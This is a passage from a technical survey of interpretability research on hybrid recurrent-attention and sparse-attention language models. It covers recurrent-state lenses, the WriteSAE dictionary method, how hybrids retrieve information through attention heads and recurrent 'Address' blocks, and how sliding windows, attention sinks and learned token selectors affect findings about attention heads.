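The opposite also happens. For a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the state. In Mamba-2, the state lens recovered unstated concepts better than the residual lens on all six types of task. On order-of-operations problems, for example, the state lens scored 0.795 and the residual lens 0.460, where 1 is perfect. Combining the two lenses gave better results than the state lens alone on five of the six.

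A probe can also read the recurrent state. *S0 Tuning* (2026) reports that, on HumanEval's programming problems, a probe on Qwen3.5's recurrent state reached an AUC of 0.93 and one on the residual stream reached 0.90. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference could easily be chance.

Finding a word in the state doesn't show that the model uses it as a concept. Wang and Reid edited the state and residual stream of Mamba-2 to replace one concept with another, and the new word entered the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. But on questions that required a further step, the models often just output the new word. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the right answer is "Isaac", not "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing only the state produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both the state and the residual stream produced it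 in none.

### WriteSAE: a dictionary of what the layer writes

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn to reconstruct the state if the researcher flattens the matrix into a long vector. But a feature found this way may mix several writes, and it can't directly replace any one of them. Each write in Gated DeltaNet is a value times a key, which makes it a matrix of rank one. Jack Young's *WriteSAE* therefore restricts every dictionary entry, or atom, to the same form:

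atom = u wᵀ

where u plays the role of a value and w that of a key. This takes 256 numbers per atom instead of 16,384. Young trained the dictionaries on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 2,048 atoms for a given head. For the head he studied most closely, only 316 atoms were active on held-out text. One responds to punctuation next to list numbers, and another to pieces of newly introduced names.

In the main test, Young removed a single write, replaced it with the most active learned atom and let the model continue. Young then compared the effect on the final prediction with the effects of deleting the write and of inserting a random atom. Inserting the learned atom did less damage than deleting the write at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, while inserting a random atom usually did more.

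Beating deletion is a weak test, however. The atom's median damage was 63% lower than deletion's in layer 9, but only 27% lower in layer 1 and 29% lower in layer 17. The atoms' special form may not explain the improvement. A flattened autoencoder did equally well in layer 9, at about 91%, when Young kept only the best rank-one approximation of each feature. On Mamba-2, matching the atoms to the model's write rule did help, with 83% against 76%.

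*WriteSAE* also derives a formula for how adding an atom should change the logit of a later token:

change ≈ (product of the α's since the write) · (w · query) · (u · output direction of the token)

The factors measure how much of the atom survives, how well the query matches its key, and how strongly its value promotes the token. The formula leaves out erasure by later keys. For eight atoms, it explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes. When Young used it to design new writes for chosen tokens, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84.6% of trials, but the predicted and actual sizes barely correlated (0.16).

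In the most striking experiment, he wrote such a direction into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength. Tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Over all 1,200 trials, which included three other groups of target tokens, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25%, but the edit failed in all 900 trials with the other groups.

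The method failed on the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model. On Mamba-2, the replacement test succeeded at 88% of positions, but the formula failed and the edits had no effect on generated text. When Young retrained the dictionary from a different seed, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match. Researchers can use the method to replace single writes in a small model, but it doesn't yet give them a stable list of what a recurrent layer stores.

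### Which tools need rebuilding?

Whether a tool needs rebuilding depends mostly on whether it assumes a particular way of moving information between tokens.

| Tool | What it relies on | Use on recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, steering vectors, logit and tuned lenses | Residual stream | Work unchanged, but miss what is only in the state |
| Activation patching | Any activation | Works, but a full patch of the memory needs the convolution history too |
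| Fact editing with ROME | A weight matrix | Works in Mamba with a different matrix |
| Attention maps | Softmax weights | LaTIM and DeltaTrace replace them |
| Attention knockout | A link between two tokens | Needs adaptation because the convolution mixes tokens |
| Sparse autoencoders | Vectors of activations | Work on the residual stream; replacing single writes needs matrix-shaped atoms |

Tools in the first row should be the starting point for a new hybrid model, since they need no knowledge of its recurrent layers. The rebuilt tools may need revision with every new design. For example, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses separate strengths for erasing and writing, while the original rule controls both with a single number, β. A method that traces or replaces writes would have to account for both strengths. If a proprietary model had recurrent layers, outsiders wouldn't know which rule it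 used.

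## How do hybrid models retrieve information from their context?

Hybrid models look up exact information through softmax attention, as transformers do, and a few attention heads do most of this retrieval. But the recurrent layers contribute more than early studies suggested. They pass those heads the item the model needs to look up, and they help form the query. Researchers have found this arrangement in hybrids with different recurrent designs, though the layers involved vary by model.

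Retrieval is a good test of whether mechanisms carry over from transformers to hybrids, because researchers know a lot about how transformers retrieve information and hybrids replace most of the layers involved. The answer also matters for some of the strongest open models, since *PrefixChain* (2026) describes both Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 as hybrids.

### Gather and aggregate

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes retrieval as a two-step process. In a multiple-choice prompt with each option on its own line, a gather head collects the content of each line into the line break at its end. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks and gives the most weight to the one after the right answer. Induction also relies on an earlier head to attach information to a position and a later head to look it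 up.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a gather head in layer 16 and an aggregate head in layer 17. They cut the model off after layer 17 and removed all the other heads in those two layers. This reduced model still scored 66% on the knowledge test MMLU, but without either of the two heads it scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The full model depends less on them. When it had to recall a value from a dictionary of 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

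Bick and colleagues report that purely recurrent models also gather and aggregate, but less precisely. The reduced Llama needed only one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score. A Mamba-2 model needed two to keep 95%, and a Mamba-1 model needed four to keep 86%.

This seems to contradict Arora and colleagues, who found that small transformers and Mamba models solve a recall task differently. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Arora and colleagues' use of very shallow models trained on synthetic data. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because the Mamba in Arora and colleagues' study also linked neighboring tokens before the lookup, though it did both within one layer.

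Recurrent models are worse than transformers at retrieval, even at large sizes. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained both kinds of model with up to 8 billion parameters and asked them to recall a birth year from a few statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. Every recurrent model scored below the transformers of its size, although some matched or beat those transformers on standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu suggests that this weakness may be the real reason hybrids keep some attention layers.

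### What happens without the attention layers

In hybrids, the attention layers take over aggregation. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the last prompt position of Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its average on tests that need little retrieval stayed at 70%. They also tested a copy of Llama with Mamba-2 layers in place of attention. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the copy's MMLU score from 33% to 50%, while restoring most other layers had little effect or lowered it.

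Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all attention in two RecurrentGemma models and in Jamba-Mini-1.6 while the models generated their answers. None of them could then find a sentence hidden in a long text. Repeating the text and the question, which helps purely recurrent models, didn't help. Without attention, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only about 7 on GLUE, so it could still do the simpler language tasks that GLUE tests. With about 15% of its attention heads active, its MMLU score was only six points below normal.

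The paper concludes that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing. The experiments give good support for the dependence on attention, but not for the claim about recurrent layers, because removing attention can show that it is necessary but not that it is sufficient. The evidence is also narrow. Every prompt hid the same sentence, about eating a sandwich in San Francisco, in at most 4,096 tokens of text, and the smaller RecurrentGemma scored only 50.3% when intact. The 15% figure is rough too, because the paper is inconsistent about how many heads Jamba can lose before retrieval collapses.

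A later experiment gives better evidence that a few attention heads are enough. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much the model's dictionary recall fell without each one. They kept the top heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads and trained the result to imitate the original. The resulting model recalled 13.2% of dictionary values with no attention heads and 99.0% with ten. With ten, its average on tests that require retrieval also reached 95% of the original model's. But these hybrids inherited their retrieval heads from a transformer, so they don't show what a hybrid trained from scratch would learn.

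Recurrent components matter more than attention for predicting ordinary text. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, a parallel hybrid whose layers each contain both attention and a recurrent component. Removing attention raised the model's perplexity from 5.6 to 17.7, while removing the recurrent components raised it to 295. The gap was larger in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but that comparison is less fair because the model has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers.

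### Swapping the two memories

A hybrid stores information about a text in the keys and values of its attention layers and in the states of its recurrent layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let a model read a context, deleted either the keys and values or the states, and then asked a question. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct or in the requested style.

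| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both memories | Attention only | Recurrent only | Falcon-H1-3B, both memories | Attention only | Recurrent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a dictionary value | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Recall a list item by its position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Speak as a given character | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

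Exact retrieval survived only through attention, with 64–98% of answers correct. The choice of language survived only through the recurrent state, at 70–79%.

A model with only one of its memories is in a state that never occurs in normal use, and it might fail for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also combined memories from two different contexts, each with its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to use. When the attention memory came from the first context and the recurrent memory from the second, both models gave the first context's dictionary value in the second context's language in at least 99% of cases. This result is the study's best evidence, because both memories came from normal text.

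The attention memory contains the language instruction, but the model doesn't follow the instruction by reading it from there. When Afendulev and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it should use, with only the attention memory available, it gave the language's name in English 90% of the time and in the language itself only 5% of the time.

The recurrent state seems to hold the gist of a text. In one test, Qwen3.5-4B had to say whether a list of words in its context, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", contained "sleep", which it didn't. With only its recurrent memory, the model wrongly answered yes to such related words in 87% of cases, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With only its attention memory, it never made this mistake, but it recognized just 71% of the words that were in the list.

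Researchers repeating these experiments have to check that their software uses the restored recurrent state. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations silently ignore it if the question is passed in as a single chunk of several tokens, which would make the recurrent memory appear empty.

### Following a key through the model

In a dictionary task, the prompt states the key to look up, but other questions require the model to work out the key first. If the prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, the model can answer "Where is the ball?" only by finding "Alice" and then using her name to find the office. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) traces such computed keys through twelve models, including hybrids and ordinary transformers.

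Their method, the crossed assay, is a form of activation patching with two stories. In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice, and she is in the office according to row 14 of the list of facts. The recipient story has different facts, and the question is where the pen is. The correct answer is the bedroom. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the donor prompt into the same layer and position of the recipient, then record which places become more likely.

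| Place that gains | Its role in the stories | What the copied state must have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Alice's place in the donor | The finished answer |
| Garden | Alice's place in the recipient | The key "Alice" |
| Kitchen | Bob's place in the recipient, in row 14 | A pointer to row 14 |
| Hall | Carol's place in the recipient | None of these (baseline) |

The size of the key effect is

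key effect = change in logit of "garden" − change in logit of "hall"

Subtracting the change for "hall" removes any effect that makes every place more likely. Repeating the copy at each layer shows where the model has the key and where it turns the key into an answer.

Nemotron-H has 52 layers, including 4 attention layers and 24 recurrent layers. The key effect grew until the input of layer 40, the last attention layer. It collapsed across that layer, while the effect for "office" jumped. The four attention layers produced 95% of the rise in the finished answer. In every hybrid that alternates attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers accounted for at most an eighth of the rise.

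A few heads did most of this retrieval, as in transformers. The researchers recorded how the copied state changed the output of each head in layer 40, then applied the changes from only eight heads to an otherwise normal run. This reproduced nearly all of the key effect in Nemotron-H and 69–75% of it in Granite-H, another hybrid.

The recurrent layers carry the key to these heads. Kale and colleagues tested this with two runs that differed only in whether the ball belonged to Alice or Bob. In the Alice run, they replaced the outputs of the recurrent layers that seemed to carry the key with the same layers' outputs from the Bob run. In all four hybrids tested, this weakened the lookup of Alice and partly replaced it with a lookup of Bob.

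In the control, replacing the outputs of other recurrent layers, which had seemed unimportant, also produced some lookup of Bob. In Nemotron-H, it produced almost as much as replacing the chosen layers did. But it barely reduced the lookup of Alice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model needs the chosen layers to find Alice than that those layers alone carry the key.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

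Most of these hybrids have a few recurrent layers after their last attention layer. If attention did all the retrieval, changing the facts stored in these layers shouldn't affect the answer. Kale and colleagues tested this with two versions of the layers' memory. In the first, Alice was in the garden and Bob was in the kitchen. The second differed only in that their places were swapped. They installed each version while the model answered a question about Alice's ball, for which the correct answer according to the prompt was "garden".

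In four of the seven hybrids, the second version multiplied the odds of the answer "kitchen" by between 1.3 and 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where it appeared in all 200 stories. These increases rarely change the answer. For example, if a model gives "garden" a probability of 90% and "kitchen" 1%, a factor of 2.7 still leaves "garden" about 33 times as likely as "kitchen".

The late layers have more influence when attention contributes less. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the exchange put the kitchen first in a larger share of the stories. The increase was 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H and 1.4 points in the hybrid with the weakest effect.

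This is consistent with the 0% retrieval that Afendulev and colleagues measured with the recurrent memory alone. They counted only exact answers, which would miss a small shift in the odds, and they mostly tested other models. In Nemotron-H, the effect also disappeared when the answers were numbers instead of places. Still, the late reads show that recurrent layers can do more than carry a key, so a score of zero on exact retrieval is weak evidence that they can't retrieve anything.

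Architecture doesn't fully determine which hybrids can do this. The effect was absent in Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 but present in Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which NVIDIA made by shrinking the 12B model.

### How recurrent layers build the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied what recurrent layers contribute to a simpler lookup. Their prompts contain a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and ask for one value. They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight blocks, each with three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. They cut the model off after each layer in turn and found that retrieval first appears at the attention layer with index 19, which they call the reader.

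They removed each of the eight recurrent blocks in turn to test whether the model needs it. They also replaced each block's output at the last token with its output from a prompt about a different key, to test whether the block determines what the model looks up. The results for two blocks differed noticeably from the rest.

Without the first block, which the paper calls Encode, retrieval accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. But a linear map applied to each token separately could replace the whole block without any loss of retrieval. The replacement did make the model worse at predicting ordinary text (perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7). Encode therefore seems to do little for retrieval except pass on each token's identity in a form that later layers can use.

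Experiments by Borobia and colleagues also suggest that damaging the first layer impairs more than retrieval. In each of five trials, they removed six randomly chosen layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 204,370 in the trial where the first layer was removed, but averaged about 350 in the other four.

The block just before the reader is called Address. When Zeng and colleagues replaced its output with the output it produced for a prompt about another key, the model answered with that other key's value in 97–99% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt. Replacing any other block's output in the same way had no effect.

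Attention compares a query with stored keys, so the Address block could be changing either. The researchers removed the block's contribution from one at a time, leaving the other intact. When they removed it from the query, the reader picked the right dictionary entry only about half the time, but removing it from the keys caused no errors. The block therefore mainly affects the query.

The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying only the state from the other prompt, just before the last token, redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at the last token redirected none.

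However, the prompts already include the start of the answer, such as "The value of mango is", so the key appears again a few tokens before the end. The block's recurrent state has to carry the key only that short distance, and the experiment doesn't test how well it would carry a key over a long one.

The choice of intervention also affects the findings. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting single layers of the Address block had no effect, while transplanting all three together worked almost every time. Removing the block reduced the reader's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer. A researcher who only patched single layers or only measured accuracy after removals would have missed the block's role.

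### Moving an Address block from Qwen to Granite

Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 use different recurrent layers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and their developers trained them independently. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an Address block from one could perform the same function in the other. The models represent information along different directions, so the researchers used ridge regression to fit linear maps that best predict one model's activations from the other's while keeping the maps' coefficients small. They did not change either model's weights.

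The table shows the receiving model's retrieval accuracy in percent. For the fourth column, the researchers inserted the donor's block but set the output of its recurrent layers to zero.

| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear map instead of block | Donor block without recurrence | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite4.0-1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite4.0-1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
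| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite4.0-7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite4.0-7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

The controls are needed because a flexible enough map could solve the task by itself. Linear maps alone never exceeded 30%, so the donor's recurrent computation must account for most of the success in the first three rows. This is unusually direct evidence that two architectures share a mechanism, up to a linear change of coordinates. Most other comparisons only show that two models behave alike or have similar features.

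The last row is a partial failure because the intact Qwen model scored 75% in the same test, which cut the model off after the reader. Granite4.0-7B splits the work between two Address blocks separated by an attention layer, and the researchers had to run the blocks in sequence without that layer.

### Larger models use more blocks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the removal and transplant tests on six Qwen3.5 models. The table gives averages over three prompt formats, in percent.

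| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (MoE) | 3 | 34 | 75 |

In the four smaller models, one Address block guides three attention layers. In the two largest, different blocks guide different attention layers, so redirecting the answer required transplanting several blocks at once.

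The recurrent layers therefore play the same role in larger models, but the simple circuit doesn't carry over. The dense 27B model answered perfectly without any of its Address blocks, while the MoE model's accuracy fell to 34%. Expert routing might explain this difference, but the two models also differ in depth and in the number of parameters they use per token.

### What matches transformers and what is new

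Hybrid models look up information in their context much as transformers do. The model first collects information locally, then a query at the end of the prompt selects a matching key from earlier in the text. A few heads perform most of this retrieval. Someone who knows how this works in Llama would know what to look for in Nemotron-H or Qwen3.5, but not which layer to look in.

Hybrid models form the query differently from transformers. Their recurrent layers can bring the key to the end of the prompt, whereas a transformer has to use attention for this because nothing else in it moves information between positions. A researcher who studied only a hybrid's attention heads would find the lookup but miss much of what determines its target. The transformer account also lacks the late reads from recurrent memory and the recurrent state's control over the output language.

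The split between exact recall and style is clearer in some hybrids than in others. Afendulev and colleagues found it in models from five families, including Kimi-Linear and Olmo Hybrid, but it weakened in larger versions of Falcon-H1, a parallel hybrid. When they combined memories from two contexts in Falcon-H1-34B, the dictionary value always came from the attention memory, but the language matched the recurrent memory in only 71–72% of cases. In both the 7B and 34B versions, attention alone preserved the character's style better than recurrence alone. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) had concluded that parallel designs preserve the distinct roles of the two components better than sequential ones. The larger Falcon-H1 models are evidence against applying that conclusion to every parallel hybrid.

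Some differences between hybrids and transformers may come from how they encode position rather than from recurrence. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) study how models retrieve an item from a list by its position or by its content. In a controlled comparison of small transformers, removing position information from the attention layers that cover the whole text cut the ratio of position-based to content-based retrieval from 0.40 to 0.14. If a hybrid relies more on content than an older transformer does, its position encoding could be the reason.

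### Do the results hold on realistic text?

The three studies from late 2026 use short, artificial prompts, either dictionaries with 8 to 30 entries or lists of 17 facts. This makes the interventions precise, because the stories or dictionaries differ in only one known respect. But real questions rarely come with a list of clearly labeled keys. The crossed assay also requires a model that can already do the task, so Kale and colleagues included only models that answered at least 60% of the prompts correctly. Allen-Zhu found that even his 8-billion-parameter models couldn't reliably answer very simple two-step questions without writing out the steps.

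Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, used more realistic questions, about texts that averaged 84,000 tokens. They let information pass from the text to the question through only one of the two memories, attention or recurrence. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions correctly with both memories, 20.2% with attention alone and 5.1% with recurrence alone. Attention is again more important, but the model loses a third of its accuracy without the recurrent memory, which suggests that the recurrent layers also contribute.

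Recurrence mattered more when the model couldn't copy the answer from the text. With attention alone, it kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text, but only 46% on the others. It also kept more of its accuracy when it needed only one piece of evidence (60%) than when it had to combine several (50%). Tests that require only exact copying, as most synthetic tests do, will therefore understate what recurrent layers contribute.

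Training can change this balance without changing the architecture. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering raised accuracy with attention alone to 25.0% but left accuracy with recurrence alone at about 5%. Lee and colleagues then added a training objective that blocked attention to the earlier text, which forced the model to rely on its recurrent state. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this substantially improved the model's use of recurrent memory and raised its overall accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Two hybrids with identical layers could therefore divide retrieval differently between attention and recurrence if their training differed.

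## What happens to findings about attention heads when attention is sparse?

With sparse attention, a head can attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Heads that work over short distances, such as previous-token heads, should carry over mostly unchanged. Heads that copy from far back can exist only in layers whose attention reaches that far, and experiments on models with attention windows have found them there. But researchers have published very little on head roles in models that select tokens with a learned component or compress their keys and values, so most conclusions about those roles are inferences from the models' design.

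### How far a window reaches

In a layer with a window of W tokens, including the current one, each token can read at most W − 1 positions back. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) shows that a stack of L such layers can pass information across up to L(W − 1) positions.

The table applies this to four models, using layer counts from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). Mistral 7B v0.1, an older model, has windows in every layer.

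| Model | Window | Windowed layers | Full-attention layers | Combined reach of windowed layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4,096 | 32 | 0 | 131,040 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,024 | 50 | 10 | 51,150 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 39 | 13 | 79,833 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 18 | 18 | 2,286 |

Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b accept much longer inputs than this, so their windowed layers couldn't carry information across a full-length input even in principle.

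Copying becomes difficult well before that limit. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears in Gemma 4's input, and "Mrs" appears again 3,000 tokens later. The previous-token head can be in a windowed layer because it only looks one position back. The induction head has to compare its query with the key at "Dursley", which a windowed layer can't do at that distance. Three windowed layers could in theory pass the pair forward through the tokens in between, but they would have to do so before the second "Mrs" appears, and for every other pair the model might need later. A full-attention layer can do the lookup in one step.

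In tests, models with sliding windows didn't relay information well enough to replace direct attention to distant tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that Mistral 7B v0.1 stops retrieving at a distance between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, about the length of one window, despite its theoretical reach of 131,000. *INTRA* (2026) put windows in 28 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether the model could find a sentence hidden in a long text. It scored 1.000 with full attention in the other four layers and 0.028 with windows there too. With 4,096-token windows in all 32 layers, it scored 1.000 on texts of 4,000 tokens but only 0.111 on texts of 32,000.

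### Where the retrieval heads are

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that alternate full attention with either windowed or recurrent layers. At each layer, they trained a probe to identify a hidden sentence from the residual stream at the last token. In models with about 0.2 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

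They also restricted one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Restricting full attention sharply increased prediction error on words that depend on distant text, while restricting the other layers made little difference. The second result tells us about recurrent layers, but not about layers with 128-token windows. The nine windowed layers in that model have a combined reach of only 1,143 tokens, so the limit didn't affect them.

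The size of the window affected when retrieval heads formed. In the model with 2,048-token windows, these heads were still spreading their attention widely when those in the other models, at the same point in training, had become more focused. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a large window already covers most of what helps to predict the next token, so learning retrieval with full attention would improve predictions little. The gap in long-context performance between designs shrank with more training, so the delay may not matter for models trained on trillions of tokens.

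Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, counted retrieval heads in models that have three attention layers with a 512-token window for every full-attention layer. They kept the size of the attention layers constant but divided the full-attention layers into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The table gives averages over three training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. RULER is a set of long-context tests scored from 0 to 100.

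| Head width | Full-attention heads | Retrieval heads | Share | RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 7.0 | 7% | 31.3 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | 35.5 |
| 512 | 24 | 6.3 | 26% | 41.2 |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changed, but their share more than tripled. So a finding stated as a percentage of heads may not carry over even between models that differ only in head width. Tokui and colleagues scored only the heads in full-attention layers, so their counts don't show whether windowed layers have any retrieval heads.

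*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has full attention in every layer. Retrieval heads were again few, and nearly all were in the second half of the model. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same is true of Gemma 4 31B. If it is, nearly all of its retrieval heads would be among the 160 heads in its last five full-attention layers, out of 1,920 heads in the whole model.

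### What short tests and local maps miss

Windowed layers can contain induction heads that work over short distances. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) names four induction heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22. Gemma 2's released code gives even-numbered layers a 4,096-token window, so the heads in layers 4 and 22 are limited to that distance. Their attention scores can't show this limit on a text shorter than the window. The random-token test for induction heads should therefore also place repetitions farther apart than the window, at more than 128 tokens in gpt-oss and more than 1,024 in Gemma 4 31B.

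The attention map of a windowed layer shows only nearby tokens, but the information the layer moves may come from much farther away. An earlier full-attention layer can copy a distant fact to a nearby token, and a windowed head can then move it the last few positions. The first layer of the model described in *InfiX-V1* (2026) uses full attention, so the input to every windowed layer can already contain information from the entire preceding text.

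Experiments that insert or delete text can also move a token into or out of the attention window. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) repacked stored tokens into new positions in Gemma 4 12B, where 40 of the 48 layers are windowed. When the original distance exceeded 1,024 tokens, the repacked model's top prediction matched the normal model's far less often, and the difference between their logits grew about tenfold. A researcher could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the deleted words.

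### Attention sinks

Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. In many models, such heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need a sink to do well on a task where the head should act only at a trigger token. A one-layer softmax model trained on the task formed a sink. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, solved the task without a sink.

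Some newer models have a built-in alternative. In gpt-oss, each head learns a number z that enters the denominator of the softmax:

weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / [ Σ exp(score(t, j)) + exp(z) ], summing over the visible tokens j

If three visible tokens each have a score of 0, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. With z = 3, each gets 0.04, so the tokens contribute very little to the head's output. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the remaining 0.87 without rescaling the other weights, and that this option is also available in windowed layers. MiMo-V2-Flash has a term like z, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

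The learned term doesn't fully replace the first-token sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers, and their strength rose and fell from layer to layer. The paper suggests that the strength varies because windowed layers often can't attend to the first token, while full-attention layers can. A low first-token score in a windowed layer may therefore reflect only the window. Someone looking for idle heads in gpt-oss should measure the learned term and the first token together.

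Windowed layers can also influence sinks in full-attention layers. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) changed the residual stream of a gpt-oss model along one direction at layer 10, which is windowed. This altered the average sink strength in full-attention layers 11, 13 and 15 on all 30 test prompts. The average difference between pushing the stream one way and the other was 0.056, and random directions had almost no effect. A patch in a windowed layer can therefore change how full-attention heads behave, even when full attention does the long-distance lookup.

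### When a selector chooses the tokens

DeepSeek (2025) added a learned selector, called the lightning indexer, to DeepSeek-V3.2. It has its own small queries and keys, and it scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

index(t, s) = Σ wⱼ(t) · ReLU( qⱼ(t) · k(s) ), over the indexer's heads j

In DeepSeek-V3.2, a selector in each attention layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all the layer's heads can read only those. On prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the selector therefore excludes nothing. Most published circuit experiments use shorter prompts than that, so repeating them on this model would not test the effect of selection.

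On longer prompts, an attention map can be misleading. Suppose a head with full attention would give token A a weight of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. If the selector leaves out A, the weights become 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The head then appears to attend most to B, and the map doesn't show whether A has zero weight because the selector left it out or because the head gave it none. Researchers need to record the selected tokens as well as the attention weights.

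Researchers also have to explain the selector itself. DeepSeek trained it only to match the main attention weights, summed over all heads, with no training signal from the text-prediction loss. In a layer with 128 heads, a retrieval head that puts all its weight on one token contributes 0.8% of the total. With 100,000 tokens, an even split would give each only 0.001%, so the selector should learn to keep that token. A head that spreads its weight over many thousands of tokens is more likely to lose some of them. These are inferences from the training method, since DeepSeek's report doesn't examine individual heads.

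*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) provides some direct evidence about what selectors choose. It studied a similar indexer on a text with one relevant line among many distractors. When the model processed the question, the indexer selected tokens from the relevant line far more often than from the others, especially the key and its value. The detailed results are for one layer. The next layer reuses that layer's selection, so a patch that changes the selection affects both.

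Patching the residual stream before a selecting layer can change which tokens the layer reads. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) points out that the set of selected tokens is the only link between the indexer and attention, in a design that GLM-5 and its successors also use. Researchers could therefore record the set in one run and force the model to use it in another, much as they replay expert choices in MoE models. Comparing the result with a patched run that selects freely would separate the patch's effect on selection from its other effects.

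Holding the selection of tokens fixed can also hide a real effect. In Kale and colleagues' crossed assay, copying the key "Alice" into another story makes the model look up Alice's place there. If that story were long, the original selection might not include her place, and the lookup would fail even though the key had been copied correctly.

DeepSeek-V3.2 differs in architecture from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus only in the selector, which DeepSeek introduced by training the existing model further. This makes the two models an unusually close pair for testing whether findings about attention heads carry over to sparse attention. They perform similarly on standard benchmarks, but no published study appears to have compared their heads. The comparison wouldn't be perfectly controlled, because DeepSeek trained V3.2 on more than 900 billion additional tokens.

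### Compressed keys and values

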